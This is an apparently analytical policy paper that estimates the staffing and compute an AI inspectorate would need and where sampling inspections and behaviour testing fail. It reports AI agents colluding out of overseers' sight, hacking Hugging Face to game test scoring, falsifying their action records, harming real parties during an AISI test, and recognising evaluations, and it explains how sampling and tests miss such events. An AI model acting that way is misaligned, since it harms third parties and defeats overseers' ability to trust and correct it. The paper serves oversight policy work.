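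Placing 11 examiners at each of 12 developers would take 132 people. Testing 12 models a year, twice each, would take 24 evaluations. Each evaluation occupies 60 people for a month, or five staff-years, so all 24 would take 120 staff-years. Evaluators spend only three-quarters of their time on evaluations, so the regulator would need 160 of them. That makes 292 examiners and evaluators, and the extra 40% brings the total to about 410.

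The same calculation as a formula is:

**Staff = 1.4 × developers × (resident examiners + evaluators per developer)**

In the base case, each developer undergoes two evaluations a year. Each evaluation lasts one month and covers five risk areas, with 12 people per area. An evaluator spends nine months a year evaluating, so the base case requires 2 × 5 × 12 × 1 ÷ 9, or 13.3, evaluators per developer.

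A staff of 410 would be about ten times the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit. Not counting support staff, it would have about 24 people for each developer, slightly more than the 20 or so examiners the OCC may have for each of the largest American banks.

The 75% figure is generous. An inspector in the invented inspectorate has 1,300 productive hours a year, about 71% of weekday working hours. An evaluator who reaches 75% has no time left to develop new tests, which an AI regulator would need to do constantly.

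### Changing one input at a time

| Change to the base case | Total staff | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 410 | – |
| 5 developers | 170 | −240 |
| 15 developers | 510 | +100 |
| 30 developers | 1,020 | +610 |
| An evaluation every four months at each developer, or three a year | 520 | +110 |
| A new major model every four months, each evaluated twice | 860 | +450 |
| Teams of 4 evaluators per risk area | 260 | −150 |
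| No resident examiners | 220 | −190 |
| Evaluators spend half their year on evaluations | 520 | +110 |
| One support employee for every examiner or evaluator, as at OSHA | 580 | +170 |

The number of developers affects the total most, because it multiplies everything else. Doubling it doubles the total, while doubling the size of the evaluation teams adds 55% and doubling the resident teams adds 45%. But 30 developers is well above the likely range of 5 to 15. Within that range, the total runs from 170 to 510, and the number of new models each developer finishes in a year matters more than the number of developers.

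The base case assumes one major model a year, which is probably its least realistic input. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a comparison of AI agents on long research tasks, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in June and early July. On 26 June, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, and by October researchers were testing GPT-6 Astra. If every developer produced new versions at OpenAI's pace and each version needed two full evaluations, the regulator would need at least 860 people.

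The inspectorate could avoid most of this increase by testing minor updates more lightly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar approach to access. Evaluators of a minor update could query the model and see little else, but would get deeper access when a model's abilities have jumped. Suppose each developer releases one major model and two minor updates a year, and each minor update needs two one-week tests with four people per risk area. The total would then be about 445 instead of 860. This reduction depends on correctly judging which updates are minor, and developers have an interest in that judgment because they would benefit from lighter testing.

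Changing one input at a time also understates how much the estimate can vary. With five developers, teams of four and no resident examiners, about 30 people would be enough. With 15 developers that each finish three major models a year, the regulator would need about 1,070.

### What real evaluations have taken

Evaluations by people outside the companies have so far used far fewer staff. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, three people investigated. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned on two days but went back twice, first to clarify how OpenAI had put together the data and then to examine a fuller set. Even if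 all three worked full time from the first visit until publication four weeks later, the investigation took less than three staff-months. The base case allows 12 staff-months for each risk area and 60 for each evaluation.

Developers have also given outside evaluators little time. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluations before release lasted from less than a week to more than 20 working days, so a full month is close to the longest that evaluators get now. The outside evaluators Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

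If the regulator sent four people per risk area for one week, all 24 evaluations would take about nine staff-years. The regulator would need 12 evaluators instead of 160, and its total headcount would fall to about 200, nearly all resident examiners and support staff.

That would probably be too few. The short periods are the ones developers agreed to, so they are a poor guide to how long a thorough test takes. With more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, repeat them and fix the ones that go wrong. Charnock and colleagues argue that better access of this kind makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

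Counting only the people who run a test also leaves out those who built the tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. Their own algorithm sent the chatbot thousands of automated questions. AISI's attack team got hacking advice out of a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours, but it already had that kind of software.

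The size of a whole testing organisation is a better guide. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who develop tests as well as run them. Using 100 evaluators instead of the calculated 160 would reduce the frontier total to about 325. AISI's size supports an estimate in the low hundreds, but it doesn't show that 100 evaluators could do all the work in the base case, because AISI has no legal duty to finish 24 evaluations a year.

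Evaluators also spend time making their own tests safe. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that several teams then worked on live monitoring, test design and tighter limits on internet access. AISI could resume most of its evaluations around the start of October. If all evaluators lost two months a year to work like this, the base case would need 206 evaluators, and the total would rise to about 470.

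### Bunched releases and incidents

The base case spreads the work evenly over the year, with two evaluations under way at any time. But developers won't finish their models at even intervals. If they finish them at random times, three or more evaluations will be under way 32% of the time, according to the Poisson distribution. The 160 evaluators can staff only two at once, because on average they spend a quarter of their time on other things.

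Having enough evaluators for four simultaneous evaluations would meet demand about 95% of the time. That would take 320 evaluators and raise the total to about 630. In a typical month, many of the evaluators would be free to develop tests, so the regulator would not need to hire separately for that work. Evaluations could cluster more than they would by chance if companies hurry to answer a rival's release.

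The evaluators could instead wait to start their tests, but only for about two weeks at most in Americans for Responsible Innovation's fictional scenario. The developer gives 45 days' notice before using a model internally, and the evaluators have 30 days for their tests. To wait longer, they would have to request more time for cause, and a staff shortage may not qualify.

Two evaluations per model may also be too few. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of the rest. Resident examiners could do much of the periodic review work and oversee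 the automated monitoring, but the base case includes nobody to investigate incidents.

Investigations would add few people. If each developer had two serious incidents a year, and each incident took three people four weeks to investigate, the regulator would need about seven more investigators, or ten people including support staff. This is a low estimate, because the METR team did not cover parts of the July incident, including how the agents later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

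More staff would not provide complete assurance, either. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence in an audit, and at the highest an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet possible, for technical and organisational reasons. An inspectorate of 410 or 1,000 people would face the same limit until researchers find ways to verify more of what companies tell inspectors.

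### What the people would cost

Governments pay much less than AI companies for the same skills. According to The Star, AISI's staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there. *TasteVal* (2026), which compared AI systems with human researchers, valued the researchers' time at $119 an hour, or about $248,000 a year at 40 paid hours a week.

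| Basis | Per person per year | 410 people |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's estimate for new AI Office work | €146,000 | €60 million |
| Top pay for most AISI staff, without overheads | $195,000 | $80 million |
| Researchers' pay in *TasteVal*, without overheads | $248,000 | $101 million |
| Full cost per employee at the OCC and PCAOB | $440,000 | $180 million |

The last row is the most useful for a budget because it includes all the agency's costs, such as offices, pensions and travel. Matching industry pay would cost far more, about $430 million a year if each of the 160 evaluators cost $2 million and each of the other 250 people cost $440,000. A regulator would have a strong reason to reserve the highest salaries for the few specialists it can't do without.

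AISI's spending suggests a higher cost per evaluator than the OCC's figure. Its budget of £66 million a year comes to at most £660,000, or close to $900,000, for each of its technical staff. Technical salaries are a small part of that, since a hundred people on the top rate would cost £14.5 million. The rest of the budget has to cover costs such as pensions, policy and operations staff, computing and research.

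Even $180 million is only about 0.3% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its recent rate.

### What the computing would cost

Evaluators also have to run the model to test it, and developers charge for that by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. A single attempt at a task is cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens per run, AISI paid about $10 on average for a run of its cyber tests and less than $60 for the most expensive one. In *Beyond Final Scores*, the average cost of a long research task ranged from $3.90 to $89.90, depending on the model.

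The cost of an evaluation depends on how many runs it needs. If we assume that an evaluation covers five risk areas, with 200 tasks in each and ten attempts at each task, it would take 10,000 runs.

| Cost per run | One evaluation | 24 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $40,000 | $1 million |
| $10 | $100,000 | $2.4 million |
| $60 | $600,000 | $14 million |
| $90 | $900,000 | $22 million |

Computing would therefore add between 1% and 12% to a staff budget of $180 million. In practice, computing can cost more. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face hack used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, according to METR, partly because they had AI agents read much of the evidence. At $119 an hour, four weeks of their time would have cost about $57,000. If testing each risk area used $400,000 of computing, 24 evaluations would cost $48 million.

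A regulator might instead run the models on hardware it controls, so that the developer can't watch the tests. *TasteVal* priced an hour on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI models, at $2.50. At that price, a month-long evaluation on 1,000 processors would cost $1.8 million, and 24 of them would cost $43 million. The number of processors is a guess, since it depends on the size of the model and how heavily the evaluators use it.

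Computing may not stay the smaller cost. Each time AISI doubled the tokens a model could use on its cyber tests, the model's success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last. The newest models kept improving with budgets above 100 million tokens. A real attacker might use that many tokens, so a test with a smaller budget can make a model look safer than it is. AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

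At $10 a run, 24 evaluations cost $2.4 million in computing. Doubling that spending three times would bring it to about $19 million and raise the limit on each run from 50 million tokens to 400 million. It would take between six and seven doublings to match the $180 million spent on staff.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running standard tests has stayed level or increased, even though a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. Running one software-engineering test cost thousands of dollars for some models. AISI has described how evaluators can save money by stopping early on tasks where the result is already clear and spending the rest of the budget on the uncertain ones, but this doesn't make a long attempt at a hard task any cheaper.

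Somebody other than the regulator may pay for the computing. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free tokens from them, so its budget understates what its work costs. In the scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, the law requires the developer to supply the computing. A legal duty would suit a regulator better than voluntary access, because a company that can withdraw access, or limit how fast evaluators use it, has some control over how thoroughly they test. The Hugging Face investigators could analyse more than a thousand long transcripts quickly only because OpenAI raised its usual limits for them.

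### AI systems in regulated uses

The second group of things to inspect is much larger. There is no official count, so the estimate below assumes 10,000 systems in the EU. It uses the coverage and the hours per inspection of four older programmes, two of them at the FDA, and assumes that each inspector works 1,300 productive hours a year.

| Programme copied | Coverage | Inspections a year | Hours each | Inspectors | With 40% support |
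|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, health inspections | 0.5% | 50 | 35 | 1.3 | 2 |
| FDA, food plants | 11% | 1,100 | 54 | 46 | 64 |
| FDA, medicine factories | 22% | 2,200 | 144 | 244 | 340 |
| SEC, investment advisers | 14% | 1,400 | 590 | 635 | Already included |

Only OSHA's hours come from a published average, which dates from 2008. The FDA figure is the most time its investigators could spend on each inspection, given how many they make. The SEC's 590 hours come from dividing its estimated examination staff by the number of adviser examinations. That staff includes managers and people who work on broker-dealers, so the figure is probably too high. A rough check comes from Stein and colleagues, who attribute about five SEC staff to ten examinations of credit-rating agencies a year, or half a staff-year (about 650 hours) each.

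The results differ by a factor of more than 300, from two people to 635. Coverage accounts for a factor of 28 between OSHA and the SEC, and hours per inspection for a factor of 17. Both are choices about how much checking is enough, and knowing the number of AI systems doesn't help a government make them. A government that inspected AI as it inspects workplaces would have only a token presence. If an inspection had a 50% chance of detecting a violation that was present, random visits would have a 0.25% chance of finding a given violation each year. Even if every discovery led to a penalty, the penalty would have to be 400 times the gain to deter a firm that keeps its profit when caught.

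The length of an AI inspection is easier to estimate than the number of inspections needed. The experts whom Stein and colleagues consulted in 2024 thought that one person would need two to eight weeks to audit how a developer manages quality, one to four weeks to audit how it manages risk, and up to two more weeks to judge the evidence. The total is four to 14 weeks, or about 150 to 525 hours. These estimates are for general-purpose models, and a tool that sorts job applications should be simpler to audit. But the range lies almost entirely between the time the FDA spends on a medicine inspection and the time the SEC spends on an examination, and it is far above the time OSHA spends on a visit.

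With those hours, inspecting 10% of the 10,000 systems each year would take between 115 and 400 inspectors, or about 160 to 570 people including support staff. This range is probably more realistic than any single row of the table, although the 10% is only a round number close to the FDA's coverage of food plants. Inspecting every system each year would take ten times as many people.

These figures are proportional to the number of systems. With 2,000 systems, 10% coverage would take 32 to 113 people, and with 50,000 it would take about 800 to 2,800. If each of the 10,000 systems had 20 users, and inspectors treated each user as a separate site, the number of people needed would rise from 160 to 570 to about 3,200 to 11,300. An authority would have good reason to inspect the maker of a system first, and visit users only where their own data or settings could cause the harm.

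The work would also fall to 27 national governments, and even the smallest would need a minimum number of staff. Dividing 160 people equally would give each member state about six to cover hiring, credit, education, policing and public benefits. If every country needed at least ten people to cover these fields competently, the EU would need at least 270, regardless of how many systems there were. Sharing teams between countries could lower that minimum, since the same hiring tool is often sold in several countries and would need only one technical examination.

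## Where does inspecting a sample of firms, sites and dates fail for AI?

In the estimates above, inspectors watch every frontier developer but visit only about a tenth of the AI systems used in hiring, credit and similar areas each year. Sampling works for restaurants and factories because no single site accounts for much of the harm, sites change slowly, the danger is on the premises inspectors visit, and the agency has a fairly complete list of sites. AI companies meet these conditions less well, and frontier developers hardly meet them at all.

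### One offender among ten developers

Suppose one of 10 frontier developers breaks a rule, and inspectors visit three of the 10 at random. They have a 70% chance of missing the only offender. The same 30% coverage would be a good result for food plants, because there are many offenders and inspectors could find close to 30% of them every year.

A 30% chance of a penalty may be enough to deter a developer. But if a developer that breaks the rules could cause most of the industry's harm, finding small violations elsewhere does not make up for missing that developer.

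Targeting inspections would help less for AI than it does at OSHA. Economists could predict which workplace inspections would prevent the most injuries because they had a decade of inspections to learn from, and 10 developers produce far too few cases for that. Inspectors visiting developers in rotation would reach each one about every three years, as the FDA does with high-risk food plants, but a developer would replace its models several times between visits.

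Full coverage is affordable because there are few developers. The base case needs about 34 people per developer, including support staff, so covering all 10 would take about 340 people, compared with about 100 for covering three. At $440,000 each, the extra 240 people would cost roughly $105 million a year, or 0.15% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its recent rate.

Some systems in the larger group also need full coverage. A fault in a tool that screens job applicants for thousands of employers harms far more people than a fault in a tool used by one employer. An authority could inspect the most widely used systems every year and sample the rest.

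### Findings that go out of date

An inspection shows what a site is like on the day of the visit. A meat plant may keep the same cold store and cutting line for years, so a finding about them stays useful. The carcasses change every minute, and inspectors examine them every working day. An underground mine changes as miners dig, and inspectors must visit at least four times a year. An AI developer may replace a model, a safeguard or an internal tool within weeks, so a finding about any of them may soon be out of date.

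If important changes come at random times, the share of the time for which the latest finding is still current is:

**(U ÷ V) × (1 − e^(−V÷U))**

U is the average time between important changes, and V is the time between visits. The table compares a plant with a developer, assuming that the plant makes an important change every three years and the developer makes one every six weeks.

| Time between visits | Plant, finding still current | AI developer, finding still current |
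|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 85% of the time | 12% |
| 3 months | 96% | 41% |
| 1 month | 99% | 71% |
| 1 week | Almost 100% | 92% |

Six weeks may be an overestimate, because companies adjust the software around a model more often than they replace the model. If six weeks is right, an annual audit like the one Illinois will require from 2028 would describe a developer's current models and safeguards for about six weeks of the year.

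Findings about governance stay valid longer than findings about models, so an annual visit is often enough to check who can stop a release or whether staff can report a concern safely. Inspectors also have to keep up with the models, which is one reason the base case needs so many people per developer.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Some dangers appear and disappear within days. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by giving AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, security problems to solve in a closed environment. To measure their full ability, it used versions less likely to refuse dangerous requests and left out the filters it applies to released products, according to OpenAI (2026).

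The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR found that from 8 July about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had unknowingly given many of them impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. The attack began on 11 July and wound down the next day, when many of the agents' runs ended.

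Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity on its own side. Neither company credits a regulator with any part in the discovery. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without naming a culprit, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

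An inspector who visited OpenAI on one random day in 2026 would have had a 1.4% chance of arriving between 8 and 12 July. With four random visits, the chance would have been about 5%. Random visits can reveal a lasting condition, such as a missing safeguard, but they will usually miss an event that lasts five days.

An inspector who arrived later could still have found the evidence, because records last longer than events. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If the number was 20,000, about 6% of them used the message board, and a random sample of 50 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of those agents. If it was 50,000, the chance would have been about 70%. Sampling would have worked well within this test, but an outside inspector would have had difficulty knowing to sample this test out of all the company's internal work.

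Reading the sampled records is also harder than selecting them. METR's investigators say the AI agents that helped them read the records were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the agents being tested had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details from their report. The investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. But if an inspectorate let companies choose the dates, its sample would no longer be random, and it could miss whatever happened the week after.

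### Tests that the law may not cover

A regulator that inspected only released products would have missed the problem. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Stan describes as OpenAI's flagship. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and deactivated after the incident. The prototype would not have appeared on a list of models on the market, and an inspector who tested the public version of Sol would have found its usual safeguards switched on.

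It is unclear whether the EU could have inspected the test. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, according to MLex (2026), but lawmakers and lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. This test was meant to be closed but ended up reaching the real world.

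Apollo Research has argued that the Act can apply once a company puts a system into use, even if only its own staff use it. The exemption would then cover only work done before any use, such as training and experiments, and a developer's internal coding assistant would fall under the law. That reading would help less with the July test, because a company that measures a prototype's hacking ability is still experimenting with it.

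According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the duties for models with systemic risk begin only when a model goes on the market, and the model chiefly responsible for the July attack never did. The article adds that there is no obvious deadline for reporting a model's unintended behaviour if it causes no measurable harm. Inspectors who wait for reports may therefore not hear of the near misses that would tell them where to look.

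OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had entered three outside organisations during tests, also gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In its first requests to leading developers, the Office asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the investigation as a test of whether the Act covers such escapes.

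If the narrow reading prevails, the AI Office could evaluate every model on the European market but would have no right to examine a test like the one in July, however many inspectors it had. With that legal right, an inspectorate could require developers to list their internal tests in advance, watch every test that uses dangerous abilities with safeguards reduced, and sample the rest.

### What no list contains

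A random sample has to come from a list, so it can't include anything missing from that list. If 10% of violations happen at unlisted sites, an agency that inspects every listed site perfectly will still find only 90% of violations. Offenders have the strongest reason to stay off the list, so unlisted sites probably have more violations on average than listed ones.

Older regulators have faulty lists too, but the error is often that they include sites that are not operating. FDA investigators regularly arrive at food plants that are idle or out of business. This wastes a visit but reveals the error, whereas visiting listed sites will not reveal a site that was never listed.

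Inspecting a sample of AI firms, sites and dates is likely to miss an undeclared training run. Developers themselves notify the European Commission when they cross the computing threshold, so a company that wanted to train a model in secret would not notify it. Other companies may not know that they have crossed the threshold. An undeclared run would still leave physical traces, because the largest models need hundreds or thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

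Copies of open models are harder to trace. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run it. The Act requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, but CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, points out that the representative has no control over the copies. A user can remove a copy's safeguards and run it on private hardware. Nobody knows how many copies exist or where they are, so an inspectorate could not calculate what share of them it had checked.

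Inspectors can reach every copy of an open model only before the developer publishes it. If the model fails an evaluation later, the developer can't recall it from people who have already downloaded it, as it could withdraw a closed model from customers. CEPS estimates that open models match new frontier abilities after about six months. If that is right, evaluators who find a dangerous ability in a closed model have about that long to prepare before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

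### Why AI chips can be sampled

Chips suit random inspection much better than models or companies do. There are millions of them, they are largely interchangeable, and unlike models, they can't be copied. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so a government could list each chip when it leaves the factory. A large training run also needs many chips at once, and inspectors have to find only one of them to prove that the run took place.

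Shavit (2023) built a proposal on this idea in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory, at times the owner could not predict. Developers would keep records of how they trained each model. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the list, check that the owner still had them and had not tampered with them, and compare the fingerprints with the records. A developer would be caught if a fingerprint matched no declared training run, or matched one that broke the rules.

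Shavit estimates how many inspectors it would take to detect a run of about 10^25 computing operations, the size at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. The calculation assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023:

- **Chips in the run:** About 1,270 chips at full speed could finish the run in 30 days. That is one chip in every 7,900.
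- **Evidence on each chip:** If chips save a fingerprint every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of saving at least one during the month.
- **Chips to inspect:** A random chip therefore has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of holding evidence. Inspecting about 19,000 chips a month gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that does.
- **Inspectors:** That is about 232,000 chips a year, or 2.3% of the total. At 1,000 chips a year each, it would take 232 inspectors.

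The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021, so the result is within the range of what governments already pay for. A developer would gain little by using fewer chips over a longer period, because inspectors would return every month and have more chances to pick each chip. Dividing the run among several owners wouldn't help either, since the calculation treats all the world's chips as one pool. Strictly, the 90% applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because a fingerprint from before a run crosses the threshold isn't evidence of anything illegal.

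Larger training runs take fewer inspections to detect. A run of 10^26 operations would use ten times as many chips, so about 23 inspectors could detect it. More inspections would be needed if there were more chips in the world, or if better methods let developers train an equally dangerous model with less computation.

The time per chip is the weakest assumption. An inspector who has 1,300 productive hours a year and checks 1,000 chips in that time can spend 1.3 hours on each, including travel. This may be realistic if owners send chips to a central site, which is one of Shavit's suggestions. At five hours per chip, the same plan would need about 890 inspectors.

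The proposal also depends on technology that was incomplete when Shavit wrote. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, some would have to be exempt because people use them for other work, and checking a fingerprint against training records raises unsolved problems. Until those are solved, inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out how they were used.

### How many chips does the United States check abroad?

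The United States already makes physical checks on exported chips to find out whether buyers have passed them on to someone not allowed to have them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, calls these "end-use checks". It completed 1,840 in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 1,786 of them after the goods had shipped, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. A bill on congress.wiki gives a total of more than 1,400 for the year before. These totals include all controlled goods, such as aircraft parts and machine tools, so the number of chip checks is lower.

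Very few people do this work. Export control officers stationed at embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,620. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reports that there were 12 of these officers in June 2025, which would mean about 135 checks each. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, testified that by July 2026 the agency had 25 enforcement officials overseas and was asking Congress for 65. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) calls the agency's enforcement resources "spread too thin" and requests an increase from 299 to 669 enforcement positions.

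A small number of checks could rule out very large diversions. Suppose BIS used each of its 1,840 checks on one chip, drawn at random from a complete list of 10 million, and found every chip in place. It could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 16,000 chips, or 0.16%, were missing. But 16,000 chips would be enough for a dozen of the training runs in Shavit's example at once. Lowering that limit to 1,270 chips, enough for one run, would take about 23,500 checks.

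In March 2026, federal prosecutors alleged a diversion that would have been well above that limit. They accused three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If each chip accounted for $40,000 of the price, that would be about 62,500 chips. Inspectors checking 300 chips at random from a list of 10 million would have had an 85% chance of picking at least one of them.

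Calculations like these apply to actual end-use checks only if officers choose the checks at random. A visit that covers 1,000 chips in one data centre also doesn't count as 1,000 independent draws, because the owner may have diverted all of them or none.

A chip can also be where it should be and still serve a customer who could not legally buy it, because companies can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre in another country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries of concern. An officer who counts the servers in such a data centre may find every one in place, but would need the owner's customer records or a system like the one Shavit proposed to learn who has been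 using them.

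## Where does testing a sample of a model's behaviour fail?

An inspectorate that reached every developer on time and tested every model would still see only a sample of what each model does. Medicine regulators can judge a batch of pills by a sample because the pills come from one mixture, a tester can pick them at random, and a pill is the same in the laboratory as in a patient. Testers also have a written pass mark, typically 90% to 110% of the labelled dose. A clean test result is much weaker evidence about an AI model, because people use the model far more often than anyone can test it, and in ways the testers did not choose. Models can also often detect when they are being tested, and many AI rules have no pass mark.

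### What a clean result rules out

As with any random sample, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − q)^n, where q is now the share of uses in which the model fails. Inspectors can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one at which (1 − q)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so:

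**Highest failure rate still plausible ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If ten thousand tests find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. That rate would mean 300 bad pills in a batch of a million, but 300,000 failures a day for a model used a billion times daily.

The table shows how many clean tests it takes to rule out rarer failures. The last column uses the average of $10 that AISI paid for one run of its cyber tests.

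| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses | Cost at $10 a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million | $30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 | $30 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 | $30 billion |

These numbers are for one model and one kind of failure, and they assume that checkers notice every failure. If the checkers miss half of the failures, the number of tests needed doubles.

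A failure rate of 0.03% may be acceptable for rude answers, but even one answer that gives usable help with a biological weapon could be too many. No affordable number of random tests can show that a model will never give such an answer.

### Why test prompts are not a random draw

The rule of three applies only if the tests are a random sample of real use. Before a model is released, there is no real use to sample, so testers write their own prompts or reuse conversations with older models. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind that no tester thought of, and the model fails on a tenth of those. The true failure rate is then 0.1%, or a million failures a day, yet the model could still pass every test. Hiring more evaluators to run more tests of the same kind would not help.

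Repeated attempts at the same task are also less independent than they look. The computing estimate for one evaluation was based on 10,000 runs, with ten attempts at each of 200 tasks in each of five risk areas. If none of the 2,000 runs in an area failed, the failure rate there could still be as high as 0.15%. If the ten attempts at a task nearly always turn out the same way, inspectors learn little more from 2,000 runs than they would from 200, and the limit rises towards 1.5%.

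Attackers make the sample even less representative. A bad pill harms the patient who swallows it, but an attacker who finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can reuse and share it.

### Long tasks and small samples

An AI agent may work on a single task for hours, so testers run each task far fewer times than they would a short question. In July 2026 UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in total with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so only one was among the other models' 79 runs.

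In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project. If that happens once in 43 runs, a team that ran the challenge ten times would have a 79% chance of never seeing it. Even 43 clean runs would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 7%.

Short tests can also miss failures that develop late in a task. When AISI's researchers later questioned Mythos 5 at different stages of the same run, it became more likely to answer that its target was simulated as the run went on, although the evidence did not support that answer. Testers can save time by starting an agent partway through a task with a summary of the earlier work, but they then depend on the summary being realistic.

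### Forecasting rare failures

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability that a given prompt produces the bad behaviour, either by sampling many answers to it or by reading the probabilities the model gives to particular words. A prompt that looks safe after one answer may fail once in 10,000 answers.

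The highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts produces a failure once in 10^6 answers, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce a failure about once in 460 answers, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no failures.

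They tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

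The researchers also forecast how likely the model is to give the harmful answer at least once across all its uses, which is what a regulator cares about most. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour over at most about 1,000 times as many uses as they tested, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion uses is a factor of a million. They also drew the test prompts and the prompts standing in for real use from the same source, so their method corrects for the size of the sample but not for unrepresentative prompts.

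*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a later paper by two OpenAI researchers, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. A developer has an interest in finding that its tests make its models look worse than they are, but the result shows that a failure rate from a test can be too high as well as too low.

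### Cars and models that recognise the test

From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements they had taken with portable equipment while driving three diesel cars. Two were Volkswagens, and one of those emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, by which time the software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

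The laboratory test could not detect this violation, however many cars were tested. Testing two cars on the road was enough to raise suspicion, because all the cars had the same software.

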